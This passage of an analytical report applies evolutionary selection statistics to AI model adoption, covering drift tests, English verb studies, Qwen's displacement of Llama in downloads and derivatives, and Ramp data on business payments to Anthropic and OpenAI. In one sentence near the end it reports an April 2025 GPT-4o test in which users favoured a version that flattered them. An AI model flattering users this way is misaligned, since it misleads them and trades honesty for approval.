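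The invented family's rise from 50% to 60% in a quarter may therefore have been due to chance. If 20 independent choosers have no preference, a shift of ten points or more in either direction happens about half the time. With 100 choosers it happens about 6% of the time, and with a million practically never, but the estimate of s is 0.41 in all three cases.

The N in the formula is seldom a simple head count. Geneticists use the effective population size, Nₑ, which is the size of an idealised population that would drift as fast as the real one. Deffner, Kandler and Fogarty (2022), in *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits*, adapted it to things people learn from each other. For a population of constant size,

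Nₑ = (N − 1)/σ²

where σ² is the variance in how many people copy each individual. If everyone copies one of R role models, Nₑ equals R, however large the population. A thousand people who all learn from the same ten therefore drift like a population of ten. In simulations, social networks with a few highly connected members also had a low Nₑ, while networks of tight local clusters could have an Nₑ above the head count.

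Download counts raise a similar problem, because one decision can produce many downloads. If chooser i accounts for wᵢ downloads and everyone decides independently, the effective number of choosers is (Σwᵢ)²/Σwᵢ². Suppose a million monthly downloads come from 500,000 people who download once each and ten companies whose automated systems download 50,000 times each. The effective number is about 40. If every chooser chooses afresh each month, chance typically moves a share of 0.2 by 0.06. The 500,000 people may not decide independently, since many may follow the same ranking or tutorial.

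Researchers who cannot count the choosers can estimate N from how much a series fluctuates around its trend. In *Reliable Detection and Quantification of Selective Forces in Language Change*, Guerrero Montero, Karjus and colleagues (2023) report estimates from around 80 to around 22,500 for English verbs. They caution that N may not closely track the number of speakers, because it also depends on how often people meet a word and how long they remember it.

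### The frequency increment test

A large change in share could come from strong selection or from drift in a small population. Feder, Kryazhimskiy and Plotkin (2013), in *Identifying Signatures of Selection in Genetic Time Series*, developed a test that can separate the two even when N is unknown. It relies on the fact that constant selection keeps pushing a share in one direction, whereas drift has no preferred direction. The test has four steps:

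1. Take the change in share between each pair of consecutive dates.
2. Divide each change by √(2v(1 − v)Δt), where v is the share at the earlier date and Δt is the time between the two. This puts the changes on a common scale, since drift moves a share further over long intervals and near 50%.
3. Calculate the mean and the standard deviation of the L rescaled changes.
4. Divide the mean by the standard deviation over √L. Compare the result, t, with Student's t-distribution with L − 1 degrees of freedom, which gives a p-value: the probability of a t at least this far from zero under drift alone.

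Under drift, the rescaled changes have a mean of zero and a variance of 1/N. The test estimates that variance from the changes, so it can be run without knowing N.

In an invented example, two families each grow from a 50% share to 84% in four quarters, so both have an average s of 0.41 per quarter.

| Family | Start | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 | t | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
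| Steady | 50% | 60% | 69% | 77% | 84% | 25 | below 0.001 |
| Uneven | 50% | 66% | 60% | 79% | 84% | 1.5 | 0.23 |

The test rejects drift for the steady family but not for the uneven one, because the uneven family's four changes vary too much to establish a direction. Smoothing a series can therefore make drift look like selection. For example, a tracker that publishes three-month moving averages would make the uneven family look steadier than it was.

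The test requires at least three dates, and shares that stay well away from 0 and 100%. It misses weak selection, because noise hides it, and very strong selection, because one type takes over before there are enough informative observations. Feder and colleagues give a rough formula for the strength of selection that is easiest to detect in a series of a given length. For a type that starts at 50%, it is about 2.9 divided by the length of the series, so with two years of quarterly data, the easiest s to detect would be near 0.37 per quarter.

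Feder and colleagues also tried the test on laboratory populations. In yeast, it detected selection on two of three mutations, though all three were probably beneficial. In a virus that infects bacteria, it detected selection on only one mutation, though most were probably beneficial. It detected so few partly because each share came from a sample of ten or fewer. A high p-value is therefore weak evidence that a change was due to drift.

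### English verbs and the grouping of years

*Evolutionary forces in language change* (Ahern, Newberry and colleagues, 2016; published in Nature in 2017 with Newberry as first author) applied the test to 36 English verbs with both a regular and an irregular past tense, using more than 100,000 American texts written between 1810 and 2009. The test found selection, at p below 0.05, in six verbs. Four of these were becoming irregular, with "dove", "woke", "lit" and "snuck" replacing "dived", "waked", "lighted" and "sneaked", although linguists generally expected irregular forms to give way to regular ones. The other two were moving towards the regular forms "weaved" and "smelled".

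The tests could not rule out drift alone for the other 30 verbs. The six positive results are also uncertain, since 36 tests at that threshold would produce about two false positives if no verb were under selection. Ahern and colleagues also showed that grouping the years of a simulated series with no selection can produce a smooth S-shaped curve, which linguists had often taken as a sign of selection.

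Researchers have to group years because many verbs are too rare to give reliable yearly shares. The 2017 analysis used periods of unequal length with roughly equal numbers of examples. *Challenges in detecting evolutionary forces in language change using diachronic corpora* (Karjus, Kirby and colleagues, 2018) repeated that analysis with 13 groupings. In most groupings, three to seven verbs still tested as under selection, but they were not always the same verbs. Only "light", "smell", "sneak" and "wake" tested as under selection in most groupings. "Sneak" did so in almost all groupings with periods of unequal length but in none with periods of equal length.

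The verb "burn" shows how grouping can hide a change. With the original periods, "burned" already had 86% of uses in the first period, so little change remained to detect. With ten-year periods, its share rose from 36% to 62% and then 82%, which looks like strong selection. Grouping can also create false positives. When Karjus and colleagues simulated 200 generations of pure drift, the test wrongly detected selection about 5% of the time in the ungrouped series, the expected rate, and more often after they merged the generations into fewer periods. A form that people first favour and then abandon can also look like drift over the whole time span.

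Guerrero Montero and colleagues later replaced the test's bell-curve approximation with one that allows for a form disappearing or taking over completely. They judged 28% of the older test's results unreliable because the changes did not follow a bell curve. Their own p-values still varied with the grouping, which they attribute to some changes in the data being harder to classify. Ten verbs showed selection most consistently across periods of 10, 20 and 40 years. Of these, only "light", "wake" and "smell" were among the original six. The ten also included "burn" and "spill", which Ahern and colleagues had given as examples where drift could not be ruled out.

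The verb studies give stronger evidence that selection acts on some verbs than they give about whether it acts on any particular verb. Asking whether selection favoured a particular AI family is like asking about a single verb, so the conclusion will be less secure. Researchers should at least check that it stays the same when the data are grouped by week, month and quarter.

Comparing many cases can also help to find the cause of selection. Guerrero Montero and colleagues compared 19 verbs ending in a "d" or "t" sound, whose regular past tense repeats a consonant (as in "betted"), with 34 other verbs. They concluded that avoiding the repeated sound tends to outweigh the preference for regular forms. One could compare s between AI families with and without a given trait in the same way. They also used their estimation method to date Spanish spelling reforms from word counts alone, so it might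 also detect when a price cut or a new default changed s for an AI model.

### When success depends on being common

So far each type has had its own s, but s can also depend on the type's current share, which is called frequency-dependent selection. It is negative if types do worse as they become more common, and positive if they do better. In *Measuring frequency-dependent selection in culture*, Newberry and Plotkin (2022) measured it in baby names and pedigree dog registrations. They sorted names into bands by current share and estimated a single s for all the names in each band.

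In the United States, names given to one baby in 10,000 grew by 1.4% a year on average, while names above one in 100 shrank by 1.6%, according to *Choosing a baby name is not as random as we think*, a news report on the study. Parents seem to avoid names that have become too common. Dog breeds followed a similar pattern, and Neuroscience News' *What's in a Name?* mentions booms in greyhounds in the 1940s and Rottweilers in the 1990s. Common words can instead become more common, as the title of *Dominant words rise to the top by positive frequency-dependent selection* (2019) indicates, since people have a reason to use the same word for a sofa as everyone else that doesn't apply when they name a child.

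AI models could follow either pattern. A widely used model attracts tutorials, compatible software and derivatives, which make it more useful, but some users prefer whatever is new. Suppose a newcomer with 1% of the market has an s of 0.41 per quarter, but its advantage shrinks as it spreads and reaches zero at a share of 10%. A forecast with constant s would give it more than half the market within twelve quarters, but its share would level off near 10%. Forecasts of virus variants have a related problem. In *SARS-CoV-2 evolution on a dynamic immune landscape*, a variant's advantage depends on how many people are still susceptible to it compared with its competitors, so the advantage changes as immunity builds up.

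Shares at a single date cannot show which process produced them. *You Name It* (Kessler, Maruvka and colleagues, 2012) found that the distribution of common and rare baby names resembles the result of pure drift, even though the forces behind the rise and fall of names are almost entirely deterministic. Newberry and Plotkin had data on changes over time in a very large number of names. They regard any band with fewer than three types as suspect, because its estimate may reflect the peculiarities of one or two types. Thousands of derivative models might meet that standard, but a market with two or three leading chatbots would not, at least in the top band.

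New types also affect the estimates. If 10% of next quarter's downloads go to models that did not exist this quarter, the existing models' combined share falls by 10%. A model that keeps its share is then growing faster than the average existing model. Newberry and Plotkin therefore measure growth against a "replacement fitness", the level at which a type would hold its share despite the newcomers. The American records omit any name given to fewer than five babies in a year. To see how much these omissions mattered, Newberry and Plotkin calculated results under both a pessimistic and an optimistic assumption about names that disappeared from the records.

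### Delays between an event and its record

An infection enters the data only when someone takes a sample, often days later. If both types grow at constant rates, the August 2026 warning from Valaška and Boďová about delays that differ between types does not apply. A type that grows as e^(rt) and appears d days late has a count proportional to e^(r(t − d)), so the delay only multiplies its count by the constant e^(−rd). This shifts the log-ratio of the two types' counts up or down without changing its slope.

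When growth rates change, the observed selection coefficient is

s_obs(t) = r₂(t − d₂) − r₁(t − d₁)

so the estimate compares the two types at different moments. Suppose one AI family's growth rate falls from 0.5 to 0.3 per quarter while its rival's falls from 0.2 to 0.1. The true s is now 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. If the rival's figures arrive a quarter late, the data give 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, half the true value. A delay common to both families would only make the whole curve late.

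Valaška and Boďová simulated epidemics in which both variants gradually ran out of people to infect. In one case, the estimated advantage was 31% too high even though a straight line explained 99.99% of the variation in the log-odds. In other cases using the same basic model, the estimate ranged from 47% too low to 61% too high. Valaška and Boďová chose these cases to show what can go wrong and did not measure real delays, so the figures are weak evidence of the typical size of the error. Similar errors are plausible for derivative models, since a large model may take longer to fine-tune than a small one and its derivatives would then appear later.

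Delays also make the most recent data incomplete. Abousamra and colleagues found that the virus counts were sometimes still changing after 30 days.

### What a series of model shares must contain

Before applying these methods to a case such as the displacement of Meta's Llama models by Alibaba's Qwen, a researcher would need:

- counts for every type and for the whole market, including new, small and discontinued models, with any minimum count for inclusion
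- new downloads or uses in each period, without smoothing, at intervals short enough to regroup
- at least three dates for the frequency increment test, and preferably many more, with shares well away from 0 and 100%
- the same definition of each type and of the market throughout
- the number of independent choosers, or at least the portion of the count that comes from automated systems and the largest users
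- the date of each event and the date when it entered the data, for each type
- the dates of price changes, new defaults and withdrawals, which could change s partway through the series

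## Open-weight models and the displacement of Llama by Qwen

At the start of 2024, developers who wanted to modify a language model usually started from a model made by the French company Mistral or from Llama, the open-weight family of the American company Meta. Two years later, most started from Qwen, the family of the Chinese company Alibaba. The change is unusually well documented because all three companies publish their weights on Hugging Face, which records downloads and lets people who upload a model name the one they built it from. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) compiles these records for about 1,500 language models from November 2023 to March 2026. The values of s below come from applying the log-odds formula to the report's published figures, which do not include selection coefficients. These values are strictly only slopes, since nobody has shown that heritable differences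 caused the shifts.

### What counts as a download or a derivative

Lambert and Brand count any request for a model's files as a download, whether it comes from a person or a program. Hugging Face gave them historical figures for the leading organisations up to 10 July 2025. Since then, their own software has recorded each model's running total every day. The older figures contained large unexplained spikes, so they removed days far outside a model's usual range, using a cut-off of 2.5 times the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the values). They did not filter the newer data, so a burst of automated downloads that they would probably have removed from the 2024 figures counts in full in 2026. This may exaggerate the recent growth.

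Lambert and Brand identify derivatives by a tag in which the uploader names the parent model. They count a derivative only if it has more than five downloads and its parent is one of the 1,500 tracked models. They exclude files that were only converted to run on a personal computer, and fine-tunes of another fine-tune if the tag names only the intermediate model. The five-download rule lets some junk through. They date Qwen's lead in new derivatives to June 2024, but attribute that month's outlier mostly to spam.

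A third measure comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models and records how many tokens each one serves. OpenRouter provided data for only the ten most used open models of each month.

### Estimates from changing shares

| Type and measure | Window | Start | End | s per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, new derivatives | January 2024 to February 2026 | 1% | 69% | 0.22 |
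| Chinese models, new derivatives | November 2023 to February 2026 | 10% | 70% | 0.11 |
| Chinese models, OpenRouter tokens | 14 months to January 2026 | 2.8% | 72.7% | 0.32 |
| Llama, new derivatives | November 2023 to February 2026 | 25% | 11% | −0.04 |
| Llama, new derivatives | August 2024 to February 2026 | 44% | 11% | −0.10 |

Each row compares a type with all other open models. Qwen's 0.22 per month is about 0.65 per quarter. Per day, it is roughly a fifteenth of the rate at which the Delta variant replaced Alpha. The starting share of 1% is rounded. If the true share was between 0.5% and 1.5%, s was between 0.20 and 0.24.

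Qwen's growth also slowed, which the average does not show. Lambert and Brand write that from May 2025 Qwen had at least 40% of new derivatives. Rising to that share from 1% in sixteen months required an s of at least 0.26, but over the next nine months s was at most 0.13. Even 0.13 may be too high, because the series ends in February 2026, the month Alibaba released Qwen3.5, and a new release tends to attract a rush of derivatives.

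The two rows for Llama differ only in their starting month. Llama's share rose from 25% to a peak of 44% in August 2024 before it fell, so selection against it looks almost three times as strong if the estimate starts at the peak. Mistral's family, rather than Llama, led in late 2023, with 57% of new derivatives that December. The share of European models, which in this data are nearly all Mistral's, fell from 58% in January 2024 to 4% in February 2026. If we measure from the start of 2024, Qwen took over far more of Mistral's share than of Llama's.

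The estimate for Chinese models as a group is half of Qwen's, although the two series end within a percentage point of each other, because other Chinese families held most of the group's 10% share at the start. By February 2026, Qwen held 69 of the group's 70 percentage points. The combined figure does not show that the other Chinese families also lost ground.

The OpenRouter estimate is the highest of the three, but it covers the shortest window, and the Chinese share did not rise steadily. In June 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek alone served 75.6% of the tokens, so Chinese models had at least that share, slightly more than their 72.7% in January 2026. On these figures, the average s of 0.32 per month combines a rate of at least 0.67 over roughly the first seven months with a slightly negative rate over the next seven.

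The ranking of the three estimates therefore doesn't show that selection acts more strongly on use than on derivatives. Showing that would require measuring both over the same months. All three estimates are also shares of the open-model market only. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites a Mozilla report in which open models have 20% of all usage by tokens but 4% of revenue.

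### A change in totals without a change in choices

The headline comparison between Qwen and Llama uses cumulative downloads:

| | Qwen | Llama | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total by September 2025 | 325.4 million | 323.7 million | 1.01 |
| Total by March 2026 | 942.1 million | 476.0 million | 1.98 |
| New downloads between the two dates | 616.7 million | 152.3 million | 4.05 |

The logarithm of the ratio of the totals rises from 0.01 to 0.68 in six months, an apparent s of 0.11 per month, but it would have risen just as much if nobody's preferences had changed. Suppose people downloaded Qwen 102.8 million times and Llama 25.4 million times in each of the six months. The ratio of new downloads would have stayed at 4.05, so s would be zero. The gap between the totals would still have grown, because they started level and Qwen's grew four times as fast.

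If the same monthly downloads continued for another six months, the totals would reach about 1,559 million and 628 million. The apparent s would drop from 0.11 to 0.04 only because the totals were catching up with an unchanged preference, but an analyst might conclude that Llama was recovering. Cumulative counts can thus make an old preference look like continuing selection, as well as hide new preferences.

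Estimating s requires new downloads at two dates, which Lambert and Brand give for Qwen and for eight other leading developers combined. Qwen's downloads rose from 87.5 million in December 2025 to 153.6 million in February 2026, while the others' rose from 61.3 million to 71.2 million. These figures give an s of 0.21 per month, close to the long-run figure for derivatives, though the agreement may be accidental. The estimate covers only two months, and Lambert and Brand warn that the release of Qwen3.5 may exaggerate the February gap.

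### Shares that reach or leave zero

On OpenRouter, Llama's share of open-model tokens peaked at 37.4% in January 2025. By August it was recorded as zero because no Llama model was among that month's ten most used. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the formula gives an infinitely negative s. If Llama's real share in August was 1%, s was −0.58 per month, and if it was 0.1%, s was −0.91. Any value in that range would be defensible, which is one reason to publish shares for models below the top ten.

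Meanwhile, Llama's share of new derivatives stayed at about a tenth from May 2025 to March 2026, even though Meta released few models in that time, so its s by that measure was close to zero. People had largely stopped running Llama through OpenRouter but continued to modify it. Part of the gap may arise because someone who fine-tunes a small Llama model can run it on a single machine and doesn't need OpenRouter. A researcher who tracked only tokens would have wrongly declared the family extinct.

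The Chinese electronics company Xiaomi released a model called MiMo-V2-Flash in December 2025, and by January the company had 27.2% of open-model tokens. Because its share started from zero, no finite selection coefficient s describes the rise. The model's entry has to be treated as the arrival of a new type, and s can be estimated only once the model has a nonzero share at two dates.

Xiaomi's entry also distorts the estimates for other developers. DeepSeek's share fell from 75.6% in June 2025 to 31.1% in January 2026, which gives an s of −0.28 per month. Leaving Xiaomi out of the January total raises DeepSeek's share to 42.7% and changes s to −0.20 per month. The second estimate measures how DeepSeek did against the models that were already there.

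### Comparing models of the same size

A model with 1.5 billion parameters routinely gets 10 to 50 times as many downloads as one with 400 billion, because it is cheaper to run and programmers use it in automated tests. Lambert and Brand found that models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about 75% of all downloads. A family that specialises in small models will therefore look successful even if each model does no better than its direct competitors. Their Relative Adoption Metric (RAM) corrects for this by comparing a model with others of similar size at the same age:

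RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) / C₁₀(b, t)

D is the number of downloads that model m has accumulated t days after its release. C₁₀ is the tenth-highest download count at that age among the leading models in size class b. The score covers seven size classes and seven ages, from a week to a year. A score above 1 means that the model would have ranked among the top ten of its class. Lambert and Brand use the tenth place instead of the average because one very popular model can raise the average far above most models' downloads.

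Two models with almost the same number of downloads can get very different scores. After 180 days, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B (120 billion parameters) had 21.5 million downloads and DeepSeek OCR (3 billion) had 21.4 million. GPT-OSS 120B scored 20.3 and DeepSeek OCR scored 2.3, because large models rarely get that many downloads. The metric also separates lasting success from a strong launch. GPT-OSS 120B scored 19.2 after a week and above 20 after six months. MiniMax M2.1, a Chinese model in the same class, scored 4.2 after a week but 0.8 after 90 days.

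RAM differs from a selection coefficient because it uses cumulative downloads and compares models at the same age, which they may have reached in different months. A model can also appear to gain on its competitors because the benchmark, which is based on their downloads, stays fixed while its own downloads accumulate. This happened between day 60 and day 90, when GPT-OSS 120B's score rose from 13.7 to 21.7 and MiniMax M2.1's from 0.68 to 0.78. Dividing each model's downloads by its score gives a benchmark of about 475,000 on both days. The benchmark probably stayed the same because of a rule that keeps the old value whenever the new one would be lower, which can happen when younger models drop out of the comparison.

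A model with a low early score can still become widely downloaded. DeepSeek V3.2 had 648,000 downloads after 90 days and a score of 0.59. By 23 May 2026 it had 16 million downloads, the fourth-highest total among models with more than 250 billion parameters.

### Bots, tests and missing copies

Some downloads happen without anyone deciding to make them. Many software projects run automated tests whenever a programmer changes the code, and each test may download a small model again. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of vLLM, a program for running language models. Its tests download OPT-125M, an old Meta model that hardly anyone uses for anything else.

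Other uses barely show up in the download counts. A company can download a model once and serve it to millions of customers. Cloud providers keep their own copies, and some developers use other sites, such as the Chinese hub ModelScope. These errors probably overstate the use of small models relative to large ones. They may therefore overstate the use of Qwen relative to DeepSeek, since Qwen has 44% of downloads among models below 10 billion parameters and DeepSeek has 47% among those above 250 billion.

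A constant error, like a constant delay, leaves s unchanged, but a growing error changes it. If automation inflated neither family's count at first but tripled Qwen's six months later, it would add ln(3)/6, or 0.18 per month, to the estimate. That is nearly as large as the s of 0.21 from the monthly downloads above. We can trust an estimate from downloads only if we know whether the automated portion changed, and Lambert and Brand's data do not separate automated downloads from the rest.

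Longpre and colleagues had access to Hugging Face's internal records, so they could filter downloads more strictly. They covered 851,000 models of all kinds, including image and speech models, from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and ignored models with fewer than 200 total downloads. For many of their results, they also applied a "rolling window filter", which counts a download only if the model was less than a year old at the time. This removes most of the automatic requests that models like OPT-125M keep receiving for years.

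The filter also removes genuine use of old models. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, so the filter would exclude its downloads from July 2025 onward. Yet the version with 8 billion parameters had 152.4 million downloads by May 2026, the most of any model in its size class. A family that releases new models every few months always has some inside the window, while one that pauses for a year drops out of the count. The filter therefore makes frequent release part of the measure of success, which alone would exaggerate selection in favour of Qwen over Llama.

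DeepSeek also ranks above Qwen in the stricter data, with 9.6% of downloads to Qwen's 4.6% among models created in the year to August 2025. In Lambert and Brand's data, which cover a longer period, Qwen has about seven times as many downloads as DeepSeek. Counting each user once a day should reduce Qwen's lead if programs fetch its small models repeatedly. But the two studies also cover different models and dates, so the cause of the reversal remains uncertain.

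Longpre and colleagues also count some downloads of Qwen models under other organisations. Groups that compress and repackage models had a large share of recent downloads, and one of them, lmstudio-community, had 16.4%. In some analyses, Longpre and colleagues instead credit each download to the base model. The choice matters for models such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which DeepSeek made by training a Llama model on outputs from one of its own models. Lambert and Brand assign models to countries by the organisation that released them, so this model's 4.6 million downloads count as Chinese, though they would count as American if credited to the base model.

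Published figures for the Chinese share of downloads vary accordingly. Longpre and colleagues found 17.1% for models created in the year to August 2025. 龙, in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*, reports a spring 2026 figure of 41% from Hugging Face. Lambert and Brand's totals imply 62% of new downloads in the year to March 2026. Much of the apparent rise across these three figures comes from differences in what counts as the market.

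### Figures from the second half of 2026

Newer counts show Qwen still growing, but they are hard to compare with the older series. In August, Fortune (2026) reported more than 3 billion downloads for Qwen in six months, against 227 million for Meta since the start of the year. Qwen's total is about 500 million a month, over three times Lambert and Brand's figure for February. Meta's is about 30 million a month, close to their 25 million for Llama. Either Qwen's downloads surged or the new count includes many models and automated requests that the old one left out. Combining the two sources would give an s of about 0.25 per month, but that estimate is unreliable until the counting rules are known to match.

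Counts of Qwen derivatives differ even for the same month. Alibaba told Fortune that there were more than 300,000. Hugging Face's August report, which the analyst firm Constellation Research quotes, gives 151,448, or 4.7 times as many as Llama. It also says developers created 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day throughout the first seven months of the year. Hugging Face's 30 November report, *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Reynolds, 2026), gives more than 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026).

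The two Hugging Face figures fit a roughly constant rate of new derivatives. Qwen's share could still have risen, held steady or fallen, depending on how many new derivatives other models had. If Qwen's s had stayed at 0.22 after February, its share of new derivatives would have passed 90% in September. Checking that prediction requires counts of new derivatives for all models in the same months, using the same counting rules as before.

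### Which traits drive adoption

We cannot tell from a slope for Qwen what developers liked about it. Qwen comes in many sizes, and Alibaba updates it often. Lambert and Brand also show that the best Chinese open models overtook the best American ones in user ratings in December 2024. They suggest that a small lead in quality can produce a large lead in adoption, because people tend to pick whichever model is best. This is plausible, but frequent releases or a wide choice of sizes would explain the rise equally well, and there are too few model families to distinguish between these explanations.

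The usual remedy, regressing success on several traits at once, follows a method that the biologists Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold introduced in 1983. With two traits, the equation is

w/w̄ = α + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + ε

Here w/w̄ is a model's success divided by the average success, z₁ and z₂ are its traits, α is a constant and ε is whatever the traits leave unexplained. Each β is a selection gradient, the change in relative success that goes with one more unit of a trait while the other trait stays the same. The selection differential S, by contrast, includes any success that a trait owes to its association with other traits. When both traits are measured in standard deviations and have a correlation of r, the two quantities are related by

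β₁ = (S₁ − rS₂) / (1 − r²)

In an invented example, models with long documentation tend to be popular (S₁ = 0.30), as do models from well-known developers (S₂ = 0.50). Well-known developers also tend to write longer documentation, so the two traits are correlated (r = 0.6). The gradient for documentation is (0.30 − 0.6 × 0.50)/0.64 = 0, so documentation has no effect of its own. The gradient for reputation is (0.50 − 0.6 × 0.30)/0.64 = 0.50. A researcher who had not measured reputation would have estimated a gradient of 0.30 for documentation and might have advised developers to write more of it.

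*Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of popularity on Hugging Face, compared 66,909 models on 31 features, mostly of their documentation, files and labels. It defined popular models as the top 10% by monthly downloads or by likes, and compared them with the bottom 80%. When ranked by downloads, popular models had a median of 451 words of documentation and unpopular ones had 234. A randomly chosen popular model has longer documentation than a randomly chosen unpopular one about 65% of the time. Popular models also had more code examples and more links to papers.

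Wu and colleagues then trained a classifier on 26 of the features together. Given one popular and one unpopular model, it ranked the popular one higher about 86% of the time when popularity was measured by downloads and 85% when it was measured by likes. To see which features mattered, they shuffled one feature's values at a time and measured how much worse the classifier became. Documentation length mattered most for both measures. Model size came second for downloads, although on its own it hardly differed between the popular and unpopular groups. Looking at features jointly can therefore reveal what separate comparisons miss, which is also the reason for Lande and Arnold's method.

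Still, these scores show only how much a feature helps prediction. Unlike selection gradients, they don't show whether more of it raises or lowers success, or by how much. Splitting models into two groups also discards the difference between a model with ten thousand downloads and one with a hundred million. Wu and colleagues state that their results are not causal and that they did not fully control for the contributor's reputation. Popularity may also lead to documentation, since developers have more reason to document a model that many people already use.

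To get a cleaner sample, Wu and colleagues excluded models with fewer than two likes, which removed 93% of those that had passed the earlier filters. The excluded models matter for estimating selection, because leaving out the least successful candidates usually makes the estimated selection gradients too small.

The answer again depends on the measure. Downloads and likes had a rank correlation of only 0.36. When models were grouped by likes, compressed models made up 31.1% of the unpopular group but 14.7% of the popular one, a difference that almost disappeared when they were grouped by downloads. People apparently use compressed copies without giving them a like. *ADK Arena* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found larger mismatches between downloads and stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes, among 51 toolkits for building AI agents. MetaGPT had the second most stars, at 67,500, but only 42,000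 downloads a month, while Anthropic's toolkit had 3,300 stars and 103.8 million downloads.

None of the 31 features describes behaviour, which is the main gap for questions about how AI will evolve. A model's documentation does not pass to its derivatives through the weights, so even a large gradient for documentation would not show how cautious or honest the next generation will be. A more useful regression would include test scores for caution and honesty, along with capability, size, licence, release date and developer. Evidence that derivatives inherit these behavioural traits would also be needed, and that requires data on which models were derived from which.

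### Whether popularity causes popularity

Hugging Face lets users sort models by downloads and likes, so a lead might sustain itself through positive frequency-dependent selection. The best test is to choose products at random and make them look more popular. Shen and Sood ran such an experiment in 2023 on Python packages, which developers also choose from a public site with visible counts (*Social Proof is in the Pudding*, 2026).

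In the first experiment, researchers raised the number of GitHub stars for 100 of 622 new packages. They asked acquaintances to star all 100 and bought 50 more stars for each of 25. The median gain over the control group was 19 stars with acquaintances alone and 69 with the purchased stars. Neither group had detectably more downloads than the control group after a month or at any of four later checks. In the second experiment, a script downloaded each of 4,814 packages 100 times, and 19,102 others served as controls. The extra downloads did not attract more real ones over the next three months.

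Both interventions were small, and Shen and Sood say they cannot rule out an effect from a larger campaign. Downloads vary so much between packages that the second experiment could reliably detect only a change of more than about 83% in the mean. The test of medians was much more sensitive and also found no increase. Earlier experiments with music and online petitions did find that early success led to more success. Shen and Sood suggest that programmers look more closely because a bad package can break their product.

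The result makes it less likely that a slightly higher count is enough to start a runaway lead among models. It is less relevant to a family that is already dominant, because the tutorials and compatible software that come with being common are useful even if the download count doesn't influence anyone. The experiments also involved people making the choices. Shen and Sood note that AI coding agents increasingly select software with little supervision, and propose giving such agents the same choice with different star and download counts.

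## Market shares of paid services and user tests of GPT-4o

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their leading models on their own servers, so there are no public downloads or derivatives to count. Researchers have to track these models through payments, token usage and revenue. These figures reflect differences in brand, price and distribution as well as differences between the models. A company can avoid most of these differences by testing two versions of one model on its own users. The best-documented case is a test of OpenAI's GPT-4o in April 2025, in which users favoured a version that flattered them.

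### Business payments

Ramp, an American company that issues corporate cards and pays bills for businesses, publishes the best regular series on business payments to AI companies. Each month it calculates the percentage of its customers, now more than 85,000 firms, that paid a given AI company. It identifies these payments by merchant name and by the items listed on receipts and bills.

In October 2025, 35.8% of these firms paid OpenAI and 14.3% paid Anthropic, according to Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic*. Ramp's lead economist, Kharazian (2026), reported a narrower gap for January 2026 in *Anthropic's breakout month*. Anthropic took the lead in April, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026). *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) shows it still leading in October. The table applies the log-ratio formula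 to these figures.

| Period | Anthropic | OpenAI | s per month, Anthropic against OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 to January 2026 | 14.3% to 19.5% | 35.8% to 35.9% | 0.10 |
| January to April 2026 | 19.5% to 34.4% | 35.9% to 32.3% | 0.22 |
| April to October 2026 | 34.4% to 44.8% | 32.3% to 40.6% | 0.01 |
| Whole year | 14.3% to 44.8% | 35.8% to 40.6% | 0.08 |

Almost all of the change came before the end of April, and since then the two companies have gained customers at nearly the same rate. The yearly average therefore does not match either half of the year.

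The series may also contain a break. *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів* (Сизов, 2026) says Anthropic overtook OpenAI in May and puts the shares at 41% and 39%. If both reports are right, each company gained almost seven percentage points in a month, although OpenAI's share had been flat or falling since October. Ramp may have changed how it identifies payments. Both shares rose by about a fifth, so their ratio hardly changed and s is largely unaffected.

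The two companies' shares add up to more than the 56.8% of firms that paid for any AI in October 2026, so at least 28.6% of firms must have paid both, compared with at least 5.3% a year earlier. Anthropic gained mostly by becoming an additional supplier. Kharazian suggests that different teams may prefer different tools, or that businesses may be trying Anthropic before settling on one supplier. If the second explanation is right, many of these firms have not yet made the most important choice, which is which supplier to keep.

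Ramp's customers are not typical of American business. Ramp's *Spring 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026) put AI adoption at 50.4%, against 18.9% in a government survey, and attributed part of the gap to its customers' greater interest in technology. Сизов notes that the sample leaves out large enterprises that manage their spending through other providers, such as American Express. Ramp acknowledges that its data also omit free tools and employees' personal accounts. The missing users are probably switching at a different pace, which would bias s. Engineering teams account for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp can assign to a department, and an office worker with a free chatbot may have different preferences.

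SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, had the highest s in October, ahead of the two leaders. Its share of firms rose from 4.1% to 6.3%, which gives an s of 0.41 per month against Anthropic. This is one month's growth from a small base, so it is weak evidence of the next month's growth.

### Customers, tokens and spending

Ramp also publishes weekly shares of tokens and of spending on them for a smaller group of firms that use its software to track token costs. All three measures moved towards Anthropic between September and October 2026, but by very different amounts.

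| Measure | September, Anthropic : OpenAI | October, Anthropic : OpenAI | Change in log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms paying | 43.8% : 40.6% | 44.8% : 40.6% | 0.02 |
| Tokens used, one week in each month | 56.1% : 40.2% | 59.8% : 37.2% | 0.14 |
| Money spent on tokens, same weeks | 51.3% : 44.2% | 60.5% : 35.1% | 0.40 |

Shares of spending changed more than shares of tokens, largely because OpenAI's average price per million tokens fell by 42.4% in those four weeks, while Anthropic's fell by 15.7%. When fitness is measured by revenue, OpenAI's price cut therefore looks like a loss of fitness.

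The weekly figures are also unstable. Kharazian reports that spending on tokens grew by 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic in October, which gives an s of −0.02 for Anthropic. Comparing single weeks instead gives an s of 0.40. Grouping the same kind of data by month rather than by week thus changes the sign of the estimate, as the choice of grouping sometimes changed the conclusion about English verbs.

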